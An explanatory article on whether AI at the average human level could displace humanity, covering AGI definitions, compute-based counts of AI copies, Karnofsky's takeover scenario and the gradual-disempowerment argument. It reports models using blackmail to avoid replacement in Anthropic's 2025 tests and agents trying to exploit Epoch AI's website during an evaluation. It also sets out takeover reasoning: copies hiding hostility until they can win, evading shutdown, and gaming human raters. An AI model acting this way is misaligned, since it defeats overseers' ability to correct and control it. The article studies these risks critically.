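# Could AI at the Average Human Level Displace Humanity?

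## What matching the average human means, and what displacement means

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do a good deal of paid desk work, and the companies that build them intend them to do much more. Many warnings about AI concern superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. A separate claim is that AI about as capable as an average person would be enough to displace humanity, because companies could run very many copies of it, without rest and at a falling price.

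People who think AI at the average human level could displace humanity describe three routes. A large population of AI systems, acting together, might overpower people by force or deception. People might instead lose their influence gradually, without any attack, as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. Or governments and the owners of AI might stop depending on the population for labour, taxes and soldiers, and so lose their main reason to serve it. Critics answer that an economy full of average-level AI would still need people to build and run it, so those people would keep an income and some bargaining power.

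Supporters and critics often misunderstand each other, in good part because "average human" and "displace" can each mean several different things.

### Which human, and at which tasks

The best-known version of the comparison comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. New York Magazine's *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023) quotes him describing AGI as "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a co-worker". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do all or nearly all economically valuable work, though authors disagree about the details and about whether physical work counts. The median human is the person in the middle when everyone is ranked by ability. Altman's phrase doesn't specify which ability, and at least three different kinds of machine would fit it.

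One meaning is a machine that matches the median adult at whatever task comes up. This is a low bar for most skilled work, since the median adult cannot write software, audit a company or read an X-ray. But the median adult can learn a job over months and then keep doing it, which is presumably why Altman mentioned hiring.

Another reading is a machine that matches the median skilled worker in every job, doing accounts as well as the median accountant and writing code as well as the median programmer. No one person has this range of skills. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, based its first scale of AI progress on this reading. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) called a system "Competent AGI" once it reached the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. They counted only adults who have the skill in question, so they would compare a system's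 English writing only with that of people literate and fluent in English. On their scale, the chatbots of September 2023 were only "Emerging", which means about equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.

The remaining reading is that AI matches a remote worker. In his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky imagined a system with no body that "can do anything a human working remotely from a computer could do". He called this "merely human-level", but he also supposed that each copy might have the skills of unusually well-paid people such as scientists, software engineers and quantitative traders. Those skills are far above average, so an argument that works for a million such workers may not work for a million median adults.

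Later definitions have tried to make the comparison more exact, and they have chosen different people to compare AI with. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) chose the "well-educated adult". They split cognition into ten abilities, following a standard theory from human intelligence testing, and gave each a tenth of the total score. A full score describes someone highly proficient in all ten, which is more than a college degree implies. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that the total can mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory would still have a kind of amnesia.

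*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a newer framework from Google DeepMind, moves the comparison back towards ordinary people. It proposes testing systems against a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Each system gets a profile across ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition, with no single pass mark. The paper describes a system above the sample's median on all ten as able to match at least half of the sample. But if the ten faculties varied independently, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all of them (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share would be larger, but a person who met this standard would still be more capable overall than the average person.

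None of these scales includes cost, which matters a great deal for displacement. An AI that does a bookkeeper's work equally well but costs ten times the bookkeeper's wage displaces nobody. The useful definition of human-level AI is therefore AI that can do a human worker's cognitive work about as well and about as cheaply, and it should specify whether that worker is an average person or a skilled professional. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more affordably than people. They state that their AGI score does not predict automation.

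Some critics doubt that any repair will work. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people differ so much in culture, schooling and access to tools that "the level of a human" has no well-defined reference point, and that the phrase makes a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a definition. This is correct in formal theory but matters less for questions about work, where employers compare a machine with the particular people they could otherwise hire. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He tested it against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on intelligence testing or the speed of learning new skills,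 and it could not be settled under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing labour.

### Ahead of the average person and behind at once

By late 2026, AI scored above the average person on many cognitive tests but was unreliable on others that people find easy.

The sharpest change came on a test of learning, described in ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The test is a set of small game-like environments without instructions, so a player must explore, guess the goal and plan. Testing showed that people could solve every one. When the test appeared in early 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to the trade publication R&D World. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with the standard software around it, and 99.9% with software that let it keep its hidden reasoning from one step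 to the next. With the software that kept its reasoning, the model needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of the levels it completed. The same model on the same games can therefore look well short of complete or better than the median person, depending on the software around it, which illustrates Aguilera Briones's point about hidden conditions.

Ordinary people long outscored AI models on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions and everyday puzzles in text. Its human baseline is 83.7%, from only nine participants. Its makers have now struck out the statement that this baseline is higher than every tested model's score.

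AI systems are less reliable with pictures and everyday chores. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98% right on a single try. When success had to be consistent over repeated tries and close variants of the same question, the average fell to 85.8%, and 73% of all wrong answers involved visual perception. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports on ShellBench, a test of 100 ordinary office errands like reconciling expenses or answering a long email thread. The best of twelve models, again GPT-6 Astra, finished 62.5%. Few employers would keep an assistant who failed four errands in ten, but without a human score on the same errands it is hard to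 say how far below an average office worker this is, since people would presumably fail some of them too.

Memory may be the more important gap, because an average person's value to an employer depends heavily on learning the job. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that AI agents still lagged behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory. Both her judgement and the zero that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 predate GPT-6.

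So AI reaches parity one ability at a time, over years, and an observer can arrive at almost any date by choosing the task. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes a 2024 interview in which Altman said he no longer thinks of AGI as "like a moment in time". Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys with a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Recent progress has made both dates look outdated, but the 69-year gap between descriptions that sound nearly alike still shows how much forecasts depend on wording.

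### Compute and the labour share

Two terms from computing and economics come up in nearly every version of the debate.

Compute is the computing capacity available to train or run AI systems. It comes from chips, most of them in large data centres, and engineers measure it either as a rate (arithmetic operations per second) or as a total (the operations used to train one system). Compute limits how many copies of a system can work at once and how quickly each can work. A company with enough money, chips and electricity can double its compute in a year or two, much faster than the human population can double. The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, estimates that the capacity of all the world's computers grew from about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in 1980 to 10<sup>18</sup> in 2007 and 10<sup>21</sup> in recent years, a millionfold increase.

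The labour share is the part of a country's income that goes to workers as pay. The rest goes to the owners of capital, which includes land, buildings, machines and compute. If a country earns 100 a year and workers get 60 of it, the labour share is 60%. If income then grows to 1,000 while pay rises to 80, workers earn a third more, but their share falls to 8%.

Restrepo derives an extreme case of this pattern. He assumes that AI can in principle do all valuable work, controlling machines where the work is physical, and that compute keeps growing without limit. Under those assumptions nobody pays a worker more than it would cost to have compute do the same job, so the compute needed to replicate a person's work sets a ceiling on the wage. Let *H* be the compute it would take to replicate the whole workforce and *Q* the compute that the economy actually has. In the long run the labour share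 can be no higher than

*H* / (*Q* + *H*).

Labour gets at most half of all income when *Q* equals *H*, and at most 1% when *Q* is 99 times *H*. Because the population stays roughly fixed while *Q* grows, labour's share falls towards zero, even though wages stay above zero and are on average higher than before AGI. The result depends on its two premises, and an economy in which AI cannot do some essential work would behave differently.

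### Four outcomes that go by one name

"Displacement" can mean that people lose particular jobs, that they lose most of their economic role, that they lose control over collective decisions, or that humanity dies out. Concluding that one of these would lead to the next requires a further argument, which writers often omit.

Even job loss does not follow from ability alone. Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system could do, and they note that legal, ethical and social obstacles may keep a capable system out of use. Restrepo distinguishes feasible automation from realised automation because it may make more economic sense to leave a task to people and use scarce compute elsewhere. An argument that a capable AI would put translators out of work has to show that employers would find it cheaper for the whole job, including mistakes and supervision, and that the law and customers would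 let them switch.

Losing a job is also different from losing an economic role, because people who lose one kind of work can move to another. To show that people would lose their economic role, one must also show that AI would take up the new work about as fast as it appears, and for less than people need to earn. In a weaker sense, people lose their economic role if everyone who wants work has it but their combined pay is a very small share of national income. Restrepo's model supports only the weaker claim.

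A population that earns a very small share of national income does not automatically lose its influence. Pensioners do no paid work and vote in large numbers, and shareholders control companies they have never worked for. Someone who expects economic decline to end in disempowerment (a state in which people can no longer command resources or influence what happens to them) needs to argue that votes, property and legal rights depend on their holders being useful, and would not last once they stopped being useful. People could also lose control while many of them still had jobs. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and hold it firmly while still relying on people for key physical tasks.

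Extinction is the form of displacement that requires the most from AI. AI systems that depend on human labour for chips and electricity would shut themselves down by killing everyone, so Cotra argues that they would first have to become self-sufficient, meaning they could keep running and copying themselves if every person dropped dead. This condition applies only to an AI that is meant to outlast humanity. Hendrycks and colleagues list "Pandemic AI", a system able to engineer and produce a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, among the kinds of AI that might arrive before AGI, and such a catastrophe could happen before robots can run power stations. Self-sufficiency would let AI systems survive without people, but there would also have to be a reason why they, or the people who command them, would kill everyone else or let them die.

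Karnofsky's essay merges the last two outcomes. He uses "defeat" to mean that people "could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", which covers both extinction and captivity. He assumes hostile AI for the sake of argument and leaves the question of why it would be hostile to later essays. He treats unemployment separately. On Cold Takes he calls mass joblessness and unrest a real concern, but says that if such things were the worst to expect from AI, he would probably still be working to help people in poor countries. Restrepo models an economy in which the labour share falls to zero and nobody is attacked, so a reader could accept his conclusion and reject Karnofsky's, or the reverse.

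## The case that many human-level AIs could overpower humanity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a superintelligent system that would improve its own design, manipulate people and invent weapons that no army could resist. In Karnofsky's argument on Cold Takes, AI systems would win without superintelligence, by becoming very numerous and controlling enough resources. He compared them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who attack civilisation using only the Internet.

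### From one system to a population

Training an AI system, the process in which it learns its abilities from data, takes an enormous amount of computation, but running the finished system takes far less. Karnofsky compares this to Windows, which cost Microsoft a fortune to develop but costs one person very little to run. A company that had just trained the first human-level system would therefore have enough hardware to run a great many copies of it.

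The copies then do paid work, and their owner can spend the earnings on more chips. Some copies can also research ways to run more copies on the same chips. Karnofsky thought this could quickly produce a population of billions, with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. Meanwhile, other companies and governments adopt AI because it is profitable, and AI systems start to help run firms and perhaps to operate vehicles, robots and weapons. The AIs could reach these numbers and take on these roles without attacking or tricking anyone.

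Karnofsky assumes hostility only in the last step of his argument. He thinks that if the AI systems can coordinate and share a goal opposed to human interests, the outcome depends on how their total numbers and resources compare with ours. He expects such systems to behave well most of the time, as a discontented population does before a revolution, and to act together once they have a real chance of winning.

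People already run the commercial part of this loop. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and capabilities. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that the leading developers' revenues would reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if they kept growing fivefold annually. But a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so companies can't immediately turn revenue into more chips. The companies also own the earnings, so the loop increases the number of AI systems without giving them control over what they earn. The AIs would have to gain that control at some later point.

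### How many copies

Karnofsky's "several hundred million" copies come from a short calculation in his footnotes:

copies running for a year = training compute / (compute per second per copy × seconds in a year)

He assumed that training would take 10<sup>30</sup> operations and that each copy would need 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so running one copy for a year would take about 3.15 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, and the computing power used for training could run about 320 million copies for a year. On Cold Takes he pointed out that this is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Working around the clock, the copies would put in as many hours as 1.3 billion people working 40 hours a week.

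Karnofsky adapted both inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much compute AI would need partly by comparison with the human brain. Both are very uncertain. His figure for the compute needed to run each copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate, and using the central estimate would cut the number of copies to 32 million. His training figure assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036, which is fairly early by that report's estimates. A later date would have meant a larger training run and more copies.

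The number of copies that can run at once also depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, the same hardware could run 320 million copies. If it took three months, the hardware must be four times as fast and could run about 1.3 billion. This assumes that the company still has the hardware, but a company that rented its chips might have spent its whole budget on training. When a reader raised this, Karnofsky answered that a company able to raise the money for a speculative project could probably raise as much again once the project had worked, which seems right.

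The formula gives a much smaller population with 2026 figures. In December 2026, Our World in Data put the computation used to train OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This is the highest estimate for any model in Epoch AI's database, although about half of the notable models there have no figure. By Karnofsky's estimate of the compute needed to run one copy, that much would run about 300,000 copies for a year, roughly a thousandth of his number. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, relays a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models for the most part used no more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, enough to run about 32,000 copies for a year.

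So the computing power used for a single training run can now run as many AI workers as a large company has employees. But the training run has become a poor guide to the hardware available, because AI companies have bought so many chips for research and for serving their users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit) in 2023 and 1.7 million in 2025. A better way to estimate how many copies could run is to divide the computing speed of all this hardware by the speed that each copy needs.

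The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives that figure as the world total as of January 2026. Chips rarely run at full speed, and Epoch AI allows for this in its working assumption that 480,000 H100 equivalents at OpenAI deliver about 10<sup>25</sup> operations a day. At that rate, 15 million would deliver about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> a day, enough to run about 36 million copies at once by Karnofsky's figure for the compute each copy needs.

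The running cost is the weakest part of all these estimates. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, tries to avoid it by counting tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI's GPT-5 was producing around 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through the equivalent of about 240,000, which would make GPT-5 equivalent to about 80 million workers. However, GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person one hour, which made it equivalent to only 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's compute by the estimated computing power of a brain gave only about 100,000.

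Li and Bye made the most recent estimate, in October 2026. They calculated how many AI chips manufacturers could build with the memory shipped from 2025 through 2027, and how many agents (continuously running sessions of a model) each chip could support. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports their result: the chips could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the most capable models. Running nonstop, these agents would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

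| Estimate | Hardware counted | Copies or workers |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, Cold Takes | One training run, around 2036 | About 320 million for a year |
| Same formula, GPT-6 Astra | One training run, 2026 | About 300,000 for a year |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | 7 million workers (400,000 to 300 million) |
| Karnofsky's running cost, all AI chips | World total, January 2026 | About 36 million at once |
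| Li and Bye, most capable models | AI chips made 2025 to 2027 | 33 to 171 million at once |
| Li and Bye, cheaper model | AI chips made 2025 to 2027 | About 1.9 billion at once |

Karnofsky's figure therefore looks attainable around the end of 2027 if it refers to hours of work and includes everybody's hardware, though slow data-centre construction could delay it. No single company can reach it yet. Epoch AI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. A similar share of Li and Bye's total would give the three companies between 7 and 51 million agents combined. The shortfall may not last long. According to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run agents grew much faster than its raw compute, which rose 2.6-fold. If capacity keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, it will grow tenfold in about eighteen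 months.

Other forecasters had predicted similar numbers. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 essay that collects such estimates, quotes the researcher Tom Davidson predicting enough hardware to run 3 million copies of GPT-5 in parallel, or 30 million of GPT-6. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher also quoted in the essay, suggested perhaps 100 million "human-equivalents" once AGI arrives.

All the recent counts measure how much AI can run, not whether an agent can do a person's whole job. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. The hardware for a very large AI workforce is arriving before AI that could fully replace an employee.

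### If the copies are only average

Without the specialist skills that Karnofsky gave his copies, some steps of his argument hold up much better than others.

The commercial loop holds up best when the AIs are only average. Average workers earn less than traders, but an owner could still profit from AIs that do average work if they cost little enough to run. In Epoch AI's example, an hour of debugging by a software engineer costs $50 to $100, while GPT-5 could do the same task for $1 to $10. Similar savings in routine office work would pay for a lot of new chips. The difficulty is finding enough work for the AIs. At current prices, customers would have to spend between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year to use even a fifth of the compute that Li and Bye project, well above the $1 trillion that the revenue trend implies. Li and Bye say that the supply of agents could exceed demand. Average-level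 copies would probably face this problem sooner than specialists, because they would all compete for the same ordinary tasks.

Research would suffer most if the AIs had only average human ability. A hundred thousand average adults cannot design an advanced chip, however long they work, because adding people doesn't help when nobody in the group understands the problem. Even copies of experts would run into limits. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, summarised in *Economic impact of AI*, Phil Trammell argues that progress with millions of automated researchers may depend on how well they can divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Without strong research, an AI population would lose what Karnofsky describes as the main route to new weapons, and his feedback loop of ever more efficient AI.

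Average copies would still have their position in the economy. Clerks, dispatchers and technicians keep much of a modern country going, and if millions of AI systems in such jobs stopped work or sabotaged it on the same day, they could do terrible damage, though they would still be a long way from defeating humanity. Working-age people would outnumber 320 million copies about sixteen to one, and people would also have the scientists, most of the weapons and physical access to the power supply. An argument that relies only on average ability has to assume either billions of copies or a society that has already handed over its weapons and infrastructure.

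However, an AI that is average overall is unlikely to be average at everything. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human help. Most professional programmers could not do this. In a population of AIs that are mediocre office workers, every one might therefore be an expert hacker. Copies could also share skills they learn on the job more easily than people usually can. These advantages make up for part of what Karnofsky's argument loses when "human-level" means average, but only in the fields where AI is strong.

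### Why AI systems would turn on people

Karnofsky assumed the AIs would be hostile without arguing for it. He explained on Cold Takes that very few things could end civilisation even if they tried, so anyone planning to build one should have to explain why it would be safe. This is a fair reason to be careful, but it doesn't show that an attack is likely.

Showing that AIs would overpower humanity, not just that they could, requires at least four more claims. AI systems would need to pursue their own aims over long periods, beyond their immediate tasks. Those aims would have to conflict with human interests badly enough to make seizing power worthwhile. Many copies would have to share the aims, or at least find it useful to cooperate. And developers would have to miss all this, or fail to correct it, before the systems were widely used. The conclusion depends heavily on how likely each claim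 is. If each had a 50% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 6%, compared with about 66% if each had a 90% chance.

Cotra and others have proposed how the first two could come about. Developers train AI partly by rewarding answers and actions that human judges rate highly. A capable system might learn to do what earns a high rating instead of what the judges want, and the two can differ whenever the judges can be fooled. Near-identical copies of one system would share this fault. Critics answer that the people who run AI have strong commercial reasons to find such faults, and that the resulting aims need not include taking over.

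The evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears mostly on whether AI systems will break rules. In 2025 Anthropic placed leading models, its own and its competitors', in fictional companies and found that some of them would use blackmail to avoid replacement, although the researchers had deliberately left them few other options. In 2026 Epoch AI reported that AI agents had tried to exploit security flaws in its website during another organisation's evaluation of AI behaviour. These cases show that individual systems will sometimes do harmful things that nobody wanted, but neither involved a lasting goal shared by many copies across different jobs, or a joint plan against people. Good behaviour in tests is also weak evidence of safety here, because a system waiting for an opportunity would behave well too.

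### Rival AIs

If many companies and governments have AI, each might keep the others in check. Karnofsky accepts that this balance would stop many dangerous actors, including a single rogue company. But he doesn't think it helps when the AI systems on every side have more in common with each other than with their owners, because then the balance that matters is between AI and people. Asked why AI systems would unite, he said there is no clear answer. He considered the chance that they would at least reasonably high, since developers use similar methods and may produce systems that resemble each other more than they resemble humans.

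His critics have a good response. A conspiracy among AI systems with different owners would need some way for them to find each other and confirm that they were on the same side, and most of the ways proposed so far would also help people catch them. If AI systems can email each other about a plot, an investigator can pose as an AI and ask to join. If they can inspect each other's inner workings to check for loyalty, their owners can inspect them as well. Karnofsky answered that nobody should take effective oversight of this kind for granted, and that his essay dealt only with what would happen without it.

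This objection is much stronger against an alliance of AIs from different companies than against copies of one model, which would start with the same aims and need far less persuading. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents were about 11% of the world total. A revolt confined to one developer's AI would therefore face much more hardware running other companies' AI, if that AI stayed loyal. Compute is divided less evenly between countries. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of global AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Chinese AI would thus be a weak counterweight to American AI that revolted.

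Competition between governments could also make the danger worse. Some critics of Karnofsky's scenario think he neglects geopolitics. A state that expected its rival to get human-level AI first would see this almost as a threat to its existence, and would probably bring the research under military control. The state in second place would then have a strong reason to hurry and skip safety work. Rivalry would give each side a reason to watch the other's AI for signs of trouble. But it would also push both to put their own AI in charge of weapons, which is one of the conditions that make Karnofsky's scenario dangerous.

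The same critics doubt that anyone could make use of several hundred million new workers within a year. Someone has to assign and coordinate their work, and a new medicine or machine still has to go through testing, regulatory approval and manufacturing. AI managers could help with coordination, and a company might foresee the problem years ahead. The delay still matters because it gives people time between the first human-level system and AI controlling a large part of the economy.

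### Warnings, switches and bodies

Karnofsky expects some warning signs before a takeover but doubts they would be enough, because in civil wars and revolutions people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success. One of his readers pointed out a weakness in this comparison. A civil war divides the population, with many people hoping to gain from either outcome, whereas an AI takeover would be bad for almost everyone, so people would have an unusually strong reason to act together.

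It is less clear whether they would do so in time. In Karnofsky's scenario, AI systems misbehave in scattered incidents and the world keeps using them, which has been accurate so far. The attempted exploits against Epoch AI's website led to a public report, while spending on AI kept rising. But these incidents involve systems that are still too unreliable to hide what they do, and warnings are most useful at that stage. Developers can study the failures and fix some of them before the systems become more capable, as long as they don't simply train the systems to conceal the behaviour.

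People could also switch the servers off. Karnofsky agrees that this would make a takeover harder, but he thinks a large population of AI systems could probably find some way to protect itself from shutdown. His view is more convincing for capable copies that act before anyone suspects them than for average ones. Hardware is concentrated enough that a few companies and one government could turn off most of the world's AI compute. But they might hesitate if AI was doing a large share of a country's work, because switching it off would stop that work and cause enormous losses over what might be a false alarm.

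AI systems also lack bodies. Karnofsky replies that remote workers already affect the physical world by paying or persuading other people to act and by operating machines from a distance. This shows that software can be dangerous, though an AI population would find it much harder to replace people than to harm them. Software can be copied almost instantly, but Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* points out that each robot has to be built in a factory staffed by human workers. The number of AI copies could therefore grow much faster than their ability to act without human help, and people could refuse to cooperate while the AIs still depended on them.

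Some of Karnofsky's critics compare the AI copies to enslaved people and note that slave revolts have usually failed, since the owners expected trouble and had the weapons. Karnofsky compares a takeover to a collision between two populations, which has often been disastrous for the weaker one. The slave revolt is the closer parallel for AI systems that run on company servers under company supervision. The collision fits better if AI systems ever hold their own territory, factories and weapons, which would be far harder for average-level copies to acquire than for the specialists Karnofsky had in mind.

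## The case that people would lose influence gradually, without an attack

Karnofsky's scenario depends on AI systems that want power and cooperate to seize it. In January 2025, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future even if no AI ever tried to take it. They later presented the paper at a large machine-learning conference as *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). It describes companies, governments and individuals handing work and decisions to AI a little at a time, usually for ordinary reasons such as cost. In this scenario, people end up unable to affect the institutions they live under, though nobody planned it.

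### Why economies and cultures have served people

Most economies produce food, housing and entertainment that people want, and most governments keep most of their citizens alive. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons for this. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence these systems without trying, because economies, states and cultures have always needed people to do the work. A country that starved its farmers would soon have no food, and one that kept its workers illiterate would fall behind its neighbours. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." The influence people have through their work is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

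The paper builds its argument from six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently suit people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. They suit people partly because people steer them on purpose, and partly because they depend on human work and thought.
3. If they come to depend on people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the outcomes can drift away from what people want.
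4. Where these systems already reward behaviour that harms people, AI will be better than people at earning the reward.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of human influence in one makes losses in the others more likely.
6. If human influence falls in all of them together, people could end up disempowered, and eventually unable to keep themselves alive.

The paper puts the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, at about 60% currently, and consumer spending at about 70% of US GDP. So people get most of their income because somebody wants their work, and companies produce mostly what people will buy. Someone who loses their pay also loses most of their say over what companies make. The consumer figure is a poor warning sign, though, because it could stay at 70% while a small number of rich shareholders did nearly all the spending.

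People could begin to lose influence without superintelligence, since AI at the level of an average worker would be good enough for a large share of jobs. The later stages, in which senior officials and company founders also lose control, would require AI that makes better decisions than the best people they could hire. If AI stayed at the average level, the likelier result would be that most people lost influence while a minority of owners, experts and officials kept theirs.

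### Why employers would hand over the work

In Harwick, an invented town of 30,000 people, the main employer is an insurance company with 3,000 staff. A rival insurer starts settling claims with AI and cuts its prices. Harwick's managers would prefer to keep their staff, but they are losing customers, so they buy similar software. Competition of this kind is the first of four incentives that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

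The second is how easily AI can be copied. A new claims adjuster takes perhaps two years to train, but a company with one working AI adjuster can run a thousand copies as soon as it has the chips. Regulation also favours AI, because the rules on minimum wages, payroll taxes, safety and dismissal apply to human employees, and few comparable rules make AI more expensive. Finally, people stop investing in human skills. Students in Harwick see what is happening and avoid the insurance course at the local college, and the company ends its trainee scheme. Five years later, even an employer who wanted human adjusters would struggle to find them.

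Governments could remove the regulatory advantage fairly easily, for example by taxing or licensing AI that does paid work. The fall in training is harder to prevent because it depends on what people expect. If enough students and employers believed that AI would soon do a job, students would stop training for it and employers would stop offering training. The shortage of trained workers would push employers towards AI even if the forecast had been too optimistic.

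Employers can also change the job to suit the machine. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, describes how Waymo began its driverless car service in marked-off parts of suburban Phoenix, which had new roads on a grid and predictable sunshine. By June 2026 its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Skorburg thinks the unreliability of current AI agents protects people from a sudden takeover for now. But he expects most ways of making AI reliable will involve rebuilding human work around it, and this worries him more than a rebellion. The insurer in Harwick might accept only claims with photographs taken from fixed angles, and stop selling the policies that lead to complicated disputes. It could then replace its adjusters with an AI considerably less capable than they were.

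### Culture and companionship

Kulveit and colleagues think culture has also stayed fairly safe for people because it depended on them. Ideas spread when people adopt them and pass them on, so a belief that left its followers dead or unable to work tended to disappear. If AI systems write most of what people read and watch, and increasingly exchange ideas with each other, a harmful idea could keep spreading without healthy human followers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post that disputes much of the paper, accepts this point.

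AI companions bring the same change into private life. A former adjuster in Harwick might come home to an AI friend that is always available and patient with her problems. She goes out less, and misses the meetings where her old colleagues are organising. The company that sells the companion earns more the longer she talks to it, and doesn't care whether she attends the meetings. Such attachments can form quickly. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, cites a controlled study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded with home robots within days and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away, although the robots could not speak. He notes that there is no conclusive evidence yet on whether AI replaces human relationships in the long term.

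The forum post's author doubts that culture would turn against people while they still had most of the money. AI might produce nearly all the culture on offer, but people would choose what to consume, and they would learn from seeing neighbours who chose badly do worse. A co-author of the paper, whom other commenters call Jan, replied that this treats preferences as fixed when culture largely creates them. As an example, he said that anonymous accounts in India and Pakistan have influenced Elon Musk's views, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people who run them.

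The example supports less than Jan wanted, because Musk remained extremely rich and powerful despite whatever he absorbed from those accounts. Another commenter argued persuasively that money may matter less than it seems in the competition for attention. If a small budget can produce material about as engaging as anything else, people who want to keep human control could compete with 1% of the resources. The cultural route is probably the most speculative part of the argument, because it requires large numbers of people to go decades without rejecting ideas that harm them.

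### How losses in one system weaken defences in another

People who lose economic power usually turn to politics. The residents of Harwick could ask the town council to limit automation, but the council now gets most of its revenue from the insurer and a new data centre. States also depend on taxpayers, so the same problem could arise on a larger scale. The insurer spends part of its savings on a campaign against limits. It is also the biggest advertiser in the local newspaper, which AI mostly writes. Councillors read an AI summary of an impact assessment that AI also drafted. The residents can still vote, but their income, the local news and the council's need for their taxes have all weakened at the same time, which makes it harder for them to resist.

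Duvenaud expects something similar in national politics. He told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that politicians would gradually become "passthroughs" for AI advice, and that this might make voters feel better represented for a while. Every party would promise to protect jobs or keep humans in charge, but competition with other countries would leave none of them with a workable way to do so.

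A slow decline also gives governments few moments when they must act. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes officials who rush to help when a sector visibly collapses but overlook a steady loss of human participation. Elections continue, and representatives approve what the algorithms recommend. If the insurer in Harwick closed overnight, the town would probably get emergency aid. If it cut 3% of its remaining jobs every year, 46% would be gone after twenty years, and no single cut would be big enough to make the national news.

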